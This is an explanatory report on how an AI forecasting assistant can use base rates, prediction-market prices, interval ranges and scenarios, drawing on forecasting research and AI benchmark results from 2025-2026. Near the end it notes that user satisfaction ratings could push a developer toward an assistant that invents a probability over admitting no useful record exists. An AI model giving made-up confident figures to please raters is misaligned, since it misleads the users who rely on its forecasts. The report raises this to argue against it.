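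A base rate can also mislead when a case has moved outside the range of its reference class. By the end of 2025, the two AI companies had more than quadrupled their revenue in a year, while companies of similar size rarely even double theirs. The growth of ordinary large companies was therefore no longer a good starting point for predicting how fast these two would grow in 2026, though they could still have slowed down.

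Sometimes a forecaster can identify what has changed before there are enough new cases to affect the rate. For the Millennium Prize problems, the change was that AI had begun to work on them. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland knew that a chief executive might be exaggerating, but this statement influenced his forecast more than anything else. It helps explain why he gave 40% for 2030 when the panel's median was about 20%. Someone who expects China to take over its AI laboratories should likewise be able to point to something the government has already done.

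Missing cases don't produce a run of errors that the assistant could notice, so it has to ask how it would have learned of a case that turned out differently. Two of the 40 customers in the payroll supplier's record gave up. If the assistant took those 40 from the supplier's own website, the true failure rate is probably higher than 5%, and it should look for former customers elsewhere.

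## When should the base rate replace the model's own estimate?

A model should use either the base rate or its own estimate, whichever is more accurate on average. The base rate ignores differences between cases, but a model that estimates each case separately may misjudge those differences. For example, if all payroll projects carry about the same risk, separate estimates are unlikely to improve on the base rate, but if the risks vary widely, even rough estimates can be more accurate.

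### The break-even point

Suppose an event has a true chance p and the assistant reports q. If the event happens, the Brier score is (1 − q)², and if it doesn't, the score is q². Weighting these by p and 1 − p gives p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the randomness of the event, so it is the same for every forecaster. The second is the squared error of the estimate. A forecaster who always reports the base rate has an average squared error equal to the variance of p, which measures how much the true chances differ within the class. The base rate therefore scores better than case-by-case estimates when:

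average of (q − p)² > variance of p within the class

Say half of all payroll projects have a 5% chance of failing and the other half have a 35% chance, so the base rate is 20%. Every project is 15 percentage points away from that rate, which makes the variance 0.15², or 0.0225. In this table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared error:

| Forecast | Typical error | Expected Brier score |
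|---|---|---|
| The true chance for each project | 0 points | 0.1375 |
| Own estimates, fairly good | 10 points | 0.1475 |
| Own estimates, break-even | 15 points | 0.1600 |
| Base rate of 20% every time | 15 points | 0.1600 |
| Own estimates, poor | 20 points | 0.1775 |

Staying within 15 points is harder than it sounds because squaring makes large errors count heavily. An assistant that was exactly right about nine projects and 50 points off on the tenth would do slightly worse than one that said 20% every time.

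The base rate is easier to beat if it comes from a small class. With only 25 past projects, chance typically moves the observed rate by 8 points, so the assistant's own estimates could be 17 points off and still be as accurate as the base rate. The base rate is harder to beat when the projects in the class have similar risks. If the riskier projects are the ones with messy old data, the assistant can split the class and use 35% for those projects and 5% for the rest, and no estimate will do better.

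The assistant can combine the base rate with its own estimate instead of choosing between them. If its errors average out to zero at each level of risk, the best forecast is a weighted average that gives its own estimate a weight of V / (V + S), where V is the variance within the class and S is the average squared error of its estimates. At the break-even point, each gets half the weight, and the expected score improves from 0.1600 to 0.1488. Estimates that are typically 30 points off should still get a weight of 20%, which brings the score to 0.1555. This is the same shrinkage used for a small class's rate, applied to the assistant's judgment. It works less well if the errors are biased, for example because users describe their projects too optimistically, since averaging reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

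Nobody can observe p for a real project, but the first term of the formula is the same for both methods, so a developer can compare their Brier scores on the same finished projects. In the example, even an assistant that knew every true chance would need about 100 projects before its lead over the base rate was twice the standard error.

### Games with known chances

Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can restart them from the same point repeatedly. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused two computer games and ran each one forward 1,000 times from every pause. The share of runs in which an event happened is a close estimate of its true chance. The games were Micropolis, a version of SimCity in which a city develops without a mayor, and FreeCiv, in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. Twenty-four AI models read a report on the current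 state of a game and gave probabilities for events such as an earthquake or the capture of a city. The base rate for each question was the average chance of the same event in the other cities or games.

These are the results for events with a true chance between 5% and 95%:

| Game | Average squared error, base rate | Average squared error, best model | Models that beat the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
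| Micropolis | 0.071 | 0.043 | 17 of 24 |
| FreeCiv | 0.074 | 0.103 | 0 of 24 |

The base rate was typically about 27 points off in both games, so the contrast between the games comes mostly from the models' own errors. In FreeCiv, the base rates correlated with the true chances at 0.47, while no model's forecasts correlated above 0.27.

The FreeCiv result is slightly weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The researchers chose questions spread evenly across the range of probabilities, so always answering 50% would also have beaten every model. The models' forecasts averaged 31%, while the true chances averaged 50%. The models also had to answer from a partial report, without seeing the base rates, and mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning helped five of the seven models that Lee and colleagues retested on 200 questions, but all seven still did worse than a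 constant 50%.

Whether a model beats the base rate also depends on which base rate it is compared with. For rare events in FreeCiv, 9 of the 24 models beat the rate for the exact question, but 23 beat the rate pooled across related questions, such as whether a civilization would complete at least one great wonder and whether it would complete at least three.

The base rate of a very broad reference class is even easier to beat. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On questions settled after June 2025, using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, though one had training data running to January 2026 and may have known some of the answers. A small Qwen model did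 worse than the base rate, at 0.234. The reference class mixes weather, sports and politics, so beating its base rate shows only that a model can tell some likely events from unlikely ones.

### Choosing a method for each question

*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a simple rule can be used to decide when to rely on the historical record. The questions came from ForecastBench, a regularly updated test that draws on data series and forecasting sites.

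One forecaster used historical frequencies. When asked whether a series would be higher in 90 days, it counted how often the series had risen over earlier 90-day periods, then adjusted the result slightly. With fewer than 20 such periods, it used a default probability that came with the question. The second forecaster imitated the system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which combines several AI agents' forecasts. In the imitation, five components each made a forecast from different evidence, and the system took the median and moved it somewhat further from 50%.

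The rule chose between methods based on features of the question. Its first version favored historical frequencies if most questions from that source had enough history and the date was no more than 400 days away. A market or crowd probability that clearly differed from 50% counted in favor of the imitation. Before each new set of questions, Wang updated the thresholds using only earlier sets whose outcomes were known.

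| Method | Mean Brier score over 16 question sets |
|---|---|
| Rule that chooses a method | 0.1839 |
| Historical frequencies | 0.1841 |
| Imitation of the multi-agent system | 0.2054 |

The rule's lead over historical frequencies was only 0.0002, and the interval for this difference includes zero. One reason for the small difference is that the updated rule used the historical forecaster for 1,004 of the 1,077 questions in the October 2025 set.

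The same question set shows how the two methods compared by source:

| Source | Questions | Historical frequencies | Multi-agent imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict counts (ACLED) | 200 | 0.111 | 0.154 |
| US economic series (FRED) | 196 | 0.229 | 0.256 |
| Wikipedia | 192 | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| Temperatures at French weather stations (DBnomics) | 190 | 0.247 | 0.233 |
| Share prices (Yahoo Finance) | 192 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
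| Polymarket | 70 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

Historical frequencies had their largest advantage on conflict counts and also did better on US economic series. They did slightly worse on temperatures, perhaps because the count mixed all seasons together, and whether it will be warmer in 90 days depends mostly on the time of year. On share prices, both methods scored about 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The low Polymarket scores are weak evidence about historical frequencies, because the historical forecaster had no series to count there and probably used the market's price instead.

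Every method in this test was a fixed formula, and the one that scored 0.2054 only crudely imitated a language model's reasoning. The test therefore can't show whether reasoning produces worse forecasts than the past record alone. It does show that a plain count of past outcomes can be a strong default, and that a developer may gain little by choosing between simple methods.

Choosing a method for each source based on past results can also make forecasts worse. Wang tried using whichever method had done best for each source in July 2024. In October 2025, this scored 0.195, worse than the 0.188 from historical frequencies alone. Knowing the best method for each source in advance would have improved the score only to 0.184.

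### When there is a market price

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can serve as a probability. It often reflects both the historical record and the latest news. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the market price had a Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.217 for the best of four models. A blend that gave the price 80% of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the price alone, so the models' estimates seem to have contained little useful information that the price didn't already reflect.

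*AIA Forecaster* reports that on heavily traded markets, the market price was more accurate than the paper's AI system, but a blend that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. On another set of questions, the system was more accurate than the price, and adding the price didn't help. An assistant could reasonably use the price of a heavily traded market as its forecast, but there is no settled answer to how much weight it should give its own estimate.

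How much weight a model should give the market price may depend on the price itself. In *TimeSeek* (2026), models came closest to matching the market when its price was near 50%. When Claude disagreed with the market by more than 20 points, it did better than the price in 81% of 68 cases where the price was near 50%, but in only 20% of 81 cases where the price was close to 0% or 100%. Over all questions, Claude still did slightly worse than the market. These results come from looking back at one set of questions, so they don't yet justify a rule, but they suggest that an assistant should be especially reluctant to contradict a market when its price is close to 0% or 100%.

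### How accuracy declines with distance

Many of the details a user supplies help only with short-term forecasts. A vote by the prime minister's coalition partner affects his chances of staying in office this year but is almost no help in predicting who will govern in ten years. As such details become less useful, the assistant's estimates have less advantage over the base rate.

Tetlock's forecasting tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, fits this pattern. Simple algorithms beat the experts, who had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. The experts also had trouble beating experts from other fields. Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell as they reached further ahead, though how quickly it fell varied by region, period and subject.

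A few of those experts also made forecasts for 25 years ahead, which nobody could fully score until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyzed forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

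These are the Brier scores (lower is better):

| Forecast | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse over longer periods partly because more events happen. About 2% of the nuclear questions had a "yes" outcome within 5 years and 12% within 25, and this increase alone worsens the score of a forecaster who states the base rate. It is therefore better to compare people's scores with the base rate's score over the same period. On borders, people's scores were about a third lower (better) than the base rate's after 5 years but only about 12% lower after 25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists'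 score was still half the base rate's after 25 years.

In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. On nuclear proliferation, specialists' scores fell only from 0.98 for 5-year forecasts to 0.97 for 25-year forecasts, and other forecasters' scores fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75. The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A country needs technology, money and a motive to build a bomb, and these change slowly, whereas borders can change in many unrelated ways.

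These base rates had an unfair advantage because the researchers calculated them from what later happened. But they also came from a very broad class, which gave Sweden and Pakistan the same 12% chance over 25 years. Specialists gave Pakistan 71% on average and Taiwan 1%. A base rate for countries with an active weapons program might have captured much of that difference. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions, such as whether a country has such a program and whether it feels an existential threat, might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts.

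The nuclear results depend on India, Pakistan and North Korea alone. The study had only 15 nuclear specialists, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. It shows that judgment can stay useful for 25 years on some subjects, but an assistant can't use it to estimate how common such subjects are.

There is less evidence on how AI models' accuracy changes as they forecast further ahead. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), accuracy declined gradually on questions that resolved later between May and August 2025. Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast quantities such as population and traffic in the simulated cities, and compared their forecasts with a base-rate method that added the changes seen in other cities to the current value. For forecasts three game years ahead, the models had an average error of 0.028, against 0.032 for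 the base-rate method. For ten years ahead, the base-rate method had the lower error, at 0.042 against the models' average of 0.050, although several of the strongest models still beat it.

If the causes are well enough understood, an assistant may be able to do better than both the base rate and its own estimate. Lee and colleagues also simulated an epidemic and gave the models its transmission rate and the number of people already infected. Standard equations using those numbers beat 17 of the 24 models and were far more accurate than the record of other simulated epidemics. But few of the questions people ask an assistant can be answered with such equations.

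### What the assistant should do

These conditions assume that the process behind the record hasn't changed.

| Situation | Best starting point | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| A long record of the same thing, and little information about this case | The base rate | Tested by Wang on data series, but only against fixed formulas |
| A good reference class, and details that probably affect the risk | The base rate, adjusted for those details | Tested in people; the right adjustment for an AI model is inferred |
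| A busy prediction market on the same question | The market price | Tested; results conflict on whether to mix in the model's view |
| A date many years away | The base rate, adjusted only for features that will last | Partly tested, in one small study of people and one simulated city game |
| No similar cases, or a record that fits very different risks | A statement that no useful record exists | Inferred |

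Most questions from users fall in the second row. The payroll user's assistant has 25 similar companies and a description of her project, but it probably has no record of how accurate its estimates of such projects have been. Without that record, it can't calculate how much weight to give its own estimate. It should stay close to 20% unless she mentions something that clearly separates failed projects from successful ones, such as the supplier going bankrupt. If a developer later collects the outcomes of a few hundred such projects, the assistant's scores on them may justify larger adjustments. This advice is an inference from the break-even condition, and none of these studies tested it on an assistant's users.

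An assistant can use a busy prediction market's price as its estimate only if the market matches the user's question. If the user asks whether the prime minister will leave within twelve months, and the market is on whether he will leave by June, the price is a minimum, because leaving by June also counts as leaving within the year. The assistant can then add the probability that he leaves in the remaining months.

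Even a long record can be nearly useless for estimating the risk of a rare event. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the risk were 1% a year, there would be a 44% chance of going 81 years without such an attack. If it were 0.01% a year, the chance would be 99%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, but a 1% annual risk implies a 63% chance of an attack in the next century, while a 0.01% risk implies a 1% chance. An assistant that picked a number between them would mostly be reporting its own prior. It should instead tell the user that the record can't determine the risk, and a range or a set of scenarios may then be more useful than a single probability.

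## When are a range and scenarios better than one number?

The payroll user's assistant could tell her that her project needs another 7 to 19 months, or that her company has a 5% to 20% chance of giving up. She can check only the first range against what happens, because the number of months the project takes will be either inside the range or outside it. Her company will either give up or finish, and neither outcome would show whether the chance was between 5% and 20%.

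A range is nearly always better than one number for a quantity, such as a price, a number of months or a casualty count. For a yes-or-no event, the assistant should usually give one probability, and add a range when reasonable reference classes disagree. Scenarios help most when different paths to an outcome call for different preparations.

### Scoring a range for a quantity

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true figure, and coverage alone is easy to game. An assistant could get 80% coverage by giving four out of five users a range of zero to a thousand months and the fifth a range of one minute.

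The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, counts width as well as misses:

Interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the true value falls outside

Here α is the probability that the interval leaves out, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the interval misses the true value adds 10 points. Suppose the true value is 35. The interval 10 to 30 is 20 wide and misses by 5, so it scores 20 + 50 = 70. The interval 5 to 50 contains the true value, so it scores its width, 45. If the true value had been 25, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 20 against 45.

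These are the scores for three answers to the payroll user:

| 80% interval | Score if the project takes 12 months | Score if it takes 22 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 months | 62 | 162 |
| 7 to 19 months | 12 | 42 |
| 1 to 60 months | 59 | 59 |

Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. Raising the top of the range by one month always adds one penalty point, but it removes 10 if the project runs past the new top. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of running past the new top is above 10%. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side. A forecaster who narrows it to seem confident, or widens it to be safe, should expect a worse score.

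If the score used raw values, a question about millions of people would outweigh a question about months. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, therefore apply the score to logarithms, so that being wrong by a factor of two carries the same penalty at any size. They asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions from the news, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. Every model's intervals were too narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with intervals that contained 79.1% of the true values, while DeepSeek v3.2's contained 61.5%. For quantities above 100,000, most models' intervals contained less than 65% of the true values.

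Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, so this problem may be shrinking. A simple change to the prompt also reduces it. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for a 90% interval instead of leaving the level unstated, its coverage rose from 68% to 75% and its score improved by about a third.

A developer can also correct the widths of a model's intervals after the model produces them. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that models' 99% intervals for estimation questions contained the answer only 65% of the time. They then used conformal prediction, which sets the width of new intervals from the errors on earlier questions. Coverage rose to 99% and the interval score fell by 54%. The developer doesn't need to know why the model is overconfident, but does need a record of similar questions with known answers.

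### Can anyone score a range for a probability?

Some ranges that look like probabilities are ranges for quantities, such as the 7% to 41% interval for the failure rate at companies of the user's size. That rate is a fact about a large group of companies, and more records would reveal it. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) scores such intervals by assuming a true rate and working out how well each method of calculating them would do on average.

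The 5% to 20% range for the user's own project is different because it comes from a disagreement between two reference classes (her supplier's customers and companies of her size), and no later record will reveal her project's true chance. The obvious ways of scoring such a range all fail. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, consider a version of the Brier score that uses the top of the range if the event happens and the bottom if it doesn't. A forecaster can then get a perfect score every time by answering "0% to 100%". If the score used the less favorable end instead, a single number inside the range would always do at least as well as the range. Using the midpoint would give 12% to 13% the same score as 0% to 25%.

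Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no score consisting of a single number is strictly proper for such probability ranges. An example shows the conflict, using the definition of a proper score in Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. Suppose Carla believes that the chance of failure is exactly 5%, while David believes only that it is somewhere from 5% to 20%. No score can reward both of them for answering honestly, because Carla's answer of "5%" would have to score better than "5% to 20%" when the chance is 5%, while David's answer of "5% to 20%" would have to score at least as well as "5%" at every chance in his range, including 5%.

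Philosophers disagree about what follows. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring imprecise credences* that we must reject one of two popular ideas, either that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth or that a rational belief can be a range. Others think the result simply reflects what imprecision is, since a forecaster who can't say whether the chance is 5% or 20% also can't say which answer will score best.

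Singh and colleagues propose a way round this, in which the person who will use the forecast announces that she will draw a rule at random for turning the range into a decision. The rule may lean towards the low end or the high end. After seeing the forecast, she draws the rule, acts on it and pays the forecaster a share of the result. Any part of the range might affect the payment, so a false endpoint can lower it. But the scheme requires the forecaster to judge their own prospects by whichever rule she draws. A forecaster who only wanted the highest average payment would do better to pick one probability.

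A developer can still check probability ranges across many questions. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* suggests adding up the low ends and the high ends. If an assistant gives each of 100 projects a 10% to 30% chance of failing, between 10 and 30 of them should fail. An assistant that always answers "0% to 100%" also passes this test, so the test can detect wrong ranges but not needlessly wide ones.

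### The case for a precise probability

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the phrase thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favorable and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion.

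Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured what such vagueness costs. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers had made on 380 questions, and rounded each one to the middle of a category. Seven categories correspond to a scale of phrases that US intelligence analysts use, from "remote" to "almost certain". Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to phrases like "we judge that". This is how much worse the average Brier score became:

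| Forecasters | 7 categories | 3 categories | 2 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters' losses are enormous partly because their scores were so low to begin with. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven categories, raises the score to 0.005, which is about 13 times higher but still tiny. On the median question, rounding to seven categories made their forecasts 10% worse. But they also lost accuracy in the middle of the scale, where their forecasts between 29% and 42% became 7% worse on average.

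Superforecasters' probabilities were precise enough to distinguish about 11 categories on average, each roughly 9 percentage points wide. The difference between 20% and 30% was therefore informative, but the data couldn't show that the difference between 20% and 21% was. These forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average, and a model's forecasts about the next decade may not be precise enough for even 11 categories.

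This is good evidence against replacing a probability with a vague phrase, but weaker evidence against adding a range, because "about 12%, or 5% to 20% depending on the comparison" keeps the number. Friedman and colleagues also argue that a range is often unnecessary for a decision. If the payroll user thinks the 5% and 20% rates are equally likely to be the right one, her chance of failure is their average, 12.5%, and that is the only probability she needs for a single bet on the outcome.

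### When one probability isn't enough

The range matters if the user can learn something before she decides. Say she can extend her license for the old software for $30,000, and giving up on the new software without that extension would cost her $200,000. If the chance that she gives up is 12.5%, her expected loss without the extension is $25,000, so she shouldn't buy it. She also shouldn't buy it at 5%, where the expected loss is $10,000, but at 20% the expected loss is $40,000 and she should.

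If she could find out which rate applies, perhaps by talking to a few small companies that know the supplier, her average cost would fall from $25,000 to $20,000, so finding out is worth up to $5,000 to her. An assistant that told her only "12.5%" would give her no reason to ask those companies.

A single probability also doesn't show how bad the outcome would be. Two diseases might each have a 5% chance of causing an outbreak this year, but one outbreak would kill 2,000 people and the other 2 million. The expected numbers of deaths are 100 and 100,000. An 80% interval wouldn't distinguish them either, because it would be zero deaths in both cases. The assistant should state the size of the rare outcome as well as its probability. It should be cautious about giving an exact upper limit, since the largest event on record is seldom the largest possible, and the models that Epstein and colleagues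 tested did badly at such extreme ranges. Describing how the worst case could happen is sometimes more honest than giving a limit.

### What scenarios add

The assistant's last estimate for the prime minister was a 44% chance of leaving within a year, after his coalition partner called a congress to vote on leaving the government. A company with government contracts also needs to know how he might leave. If he resigns and a party colleague takes over, its contracts are probably safe. If the partner leaves the government and forces an election, the company may want to finish negotiations before election day. Considering scenarios can also reveal ones the user had overlooked, such as the payroll supplier going bankrupt.

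Scenario planners often leave out probabilities. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, describe the planners' view that there are too many possible futures to judge anything except which ones are plausible. That view is reasonable when nobody knows the odds, but a company can't prepare equally for every future, so it needs at least a rough idea of which ones are likely.

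One risk of using scenarios is that describing how something could happen makes it seem more likely. In experiments with political experts, Tetlock found that elaborating scenarios raised the probabilities they assigned, until the probabilities of the alternatives added up to more than one. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book calls this a danger of open-mindedness, which was otherwise a mark of the best experts. People who can easily imagine how something might happen may find too many alternatives likely at once.

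*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains the effect. The idea is that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description brings some amount of evidence to mind, called its support:

Judged probability of A rather than B = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose "he leaves office" has a support of 44 and "he stays" has 56, so people put his chance of leaving at 44%. Now somebody lists three ways he could leave: his partner quits (28), the inquiry forces him out (20), or something else happens, such as illness (16). These add up to 64 rather than 44 because each item reminds people of evidence they hadn't considered. People now put his chance of leaving at 64/(64 + 56), or 53%, even though his situation hasn't changed.

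Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate the percentage of couples with a certain number of children, using the last digit of their own phone number as the number of children. This was to rule out the possibility that people take a detailed list as a hint from whoever wrote it. The digit contained no hint, but the percentages still added up to more than 100. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the total was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

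### Fixing the total first

Dividing each probability by the total doesn't fully solve the problem. If the assistant gave the three paths to leaving 28%, 20% and 16%, and staying 56%, the total would be 120%. Dividing by 1.2 brings it back to 100%, but the chance of leaving is still 53%, because the outcome split into more items still gets an inflated share.

It is better to set the total before writing scenarios and then divide it among paths that can't overlap. Keeping the 44% and splitting it in the same proportions gives 19% for the partner quitting, 14% for the inquiry and 11% for anything else. The base rate already covers unlisted paths, so thinking of a new one isn't a reason to raise the total, unless that path couldn't have affected the earlier cases.

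Correcting probabilities late may still be better than not correcting them at all. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysts' probabilities also shifted when someone split a possibility into parts, even if the analysts used a structured method for comparing hypotheses. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to one and then combining the analysts' judgments reduced the average error by 61%, though combining judgments usually helps on its own. Mellers and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project's scenario training simply warned volunteers not to let the probabilities of exclusive outcomes add up to more than one.

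In a *Foreign Affairs* article, summarized in New America's *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), Peter Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts. Governments would imagine several futures and then ask forecasters about early signs of each one. According to Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball*, this gives policymakers "regular updates as to which one is likely to emerge", though Good Judgment sells forecasts and so has an interest in the idea. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a method from RAND and Metaculus, builds on the proposal with forecasting questions about the forces that are both most important and most uncertain.

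For the prime minister, the most useful early sign is the partner's vote. If the party votes to stay for the rest of the year, the assistant can remove that path's 19%. The other two paths account for 25 of the remaining 81 percentage points, so his chance of leaving falls to 31%. This assumes the vote doesn't affect the inquiry. With the scenarios laid out, the user can also see why the forecast moved, which they couldn't from a new number alone.

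### How people receive uncertain answers

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, found that people followed advice more often when it came with a range in 11 of 12 studies, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The studies had 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports matches for money. After making a prediction, each participant saw advice from a statistical model or a person. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. The results are evidence against many advisers' assumption that people will ignore them if they admit uncertainty.

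This is encouraging for an assistant that gives honest ranges, but the effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice. The ranges in these studies also came from real data, while a model's own ranges tend to be too narrow. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range may persuade people whose own guess falls outside it. If so, a range that is too narrow could persuade more people merely because it excludes more of their guesses.

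How an adviser expresses uncertainty matters more than whether they express it. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that people in earlier studies liked advice with probabilities or ranges at least as much as certain advice, but disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably". *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model's use of "I'm not sure, but..." made users less confident in the model and less likely to rely on it. An assistant should therefore put its uncertainty into the numbers and explain where it comes from. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes uncertainty that a forecaster can express as a range from the forecaster's confidence in the forecast, which usually has to be put into words. For example,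 "between 7 and 19 months, based on only 25 companies" gives the user a range and an indication of how much confidence to place in it.

People dislike it when an AI refuses to answer. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared AI responses, which included correct answers, false answers and refusals. People rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They were more satisfied with false answers, even though they recognized them as less accurate than the correct ones. A short explanation, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when 2 of the 18 responses were refusals, but made no significant difference when 4 were. Refusing also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate.

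These were factual questions with known answers, and people may be more forgiving when nobody could know the answer. Still, a developer who relied on users' ratings would have a reason to prefer an invented probability to an honest admission that no useful record exists. Instead of just refusing, an assistant can give the user what it does have, such as the two conflicting rates or the early signs to watch for.

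General warnings seem to achieve less. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people told about the risks of AI health answers trusted the models less, but they were just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on an answer. A standard reminder that forecasts can be wrong probably won't help the payroll user much, because it applies equally to every forecast.

### A model answer

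The answer below starts with the reference class and uses made-up figures. The percentages for the three scenarios add up to 100% because they come from counts of 10, 10 and 5 companies out of 25. The changes in the last paragraph are the assistant's judgment.

> I found 25 companies of about your size that had replaced their payroll software, and looked at what happened to each after the first six months. Five gave up. Of the 20 that finished, half needed 12 more months or less, 16 needed between 7 and 19, and none finished in the four months your supplier promises. If your project finishes, my best estimate is 12 more months, with an 80% chance of 7 to 19. I'd put the chance that you give up and go back to the old software at about 20%, though with so few companies the real rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 32%. Only 5% of your supplier's other customers gave up, but they were all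 much larger than you. I'd put the chance that the third module needs only small fixes and you finish within 12 months at 40%, and the chance that it needs major work and you finish later at 40%. If the new system gets through a full trial payroll without serious errors, I'd lower the chance of giving up to about 10%. If the supplier misses its next deadline by more than a month, I'd raise it to about 30%. I'd make sure you can keep using the old software for at least 19 months. Has anyone at your company done this before?

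## How well do current models use base rates?

Current models use a base rate almost perfectly when a question states it, and the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on public tests. It is much less clear how well models can find a base rate themselves, which the payroll user needs her assistant to do.

### AI and human forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, the test on which Wang compared forecasting methods, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask whether a figure such as a temperature or a share price will be higher on a later date. Market questions come from forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top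 system, from a company called Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with parity, but also with a modest difference in either direction.

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard that scores only dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models have an advantage on these questions because answering them mostly involves looking up data and establishing base rates. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked just above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first named AI system to do so.

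Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the superforecasters made theirs mostly alone and with little updating. They normally work in teams, which improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project's experiments. The institute accepts that comparing new systems with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new forecasts in fall 2026. Good Judgment's objection is a good reason to doubt that AI has matched superforecasters at their best, but it doesn't establish the size of the remaining gap.

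Metaculus compares bots, which are automated forecasters built on language models, with up-to-date human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

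Four of the ten professionals still outranked every bot. Most bots were much weaker than the top ten, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. An ordinary assistant may forecast less well than the headline results suggest, because the leading systems add their own search, data and averaging to the underlying models.

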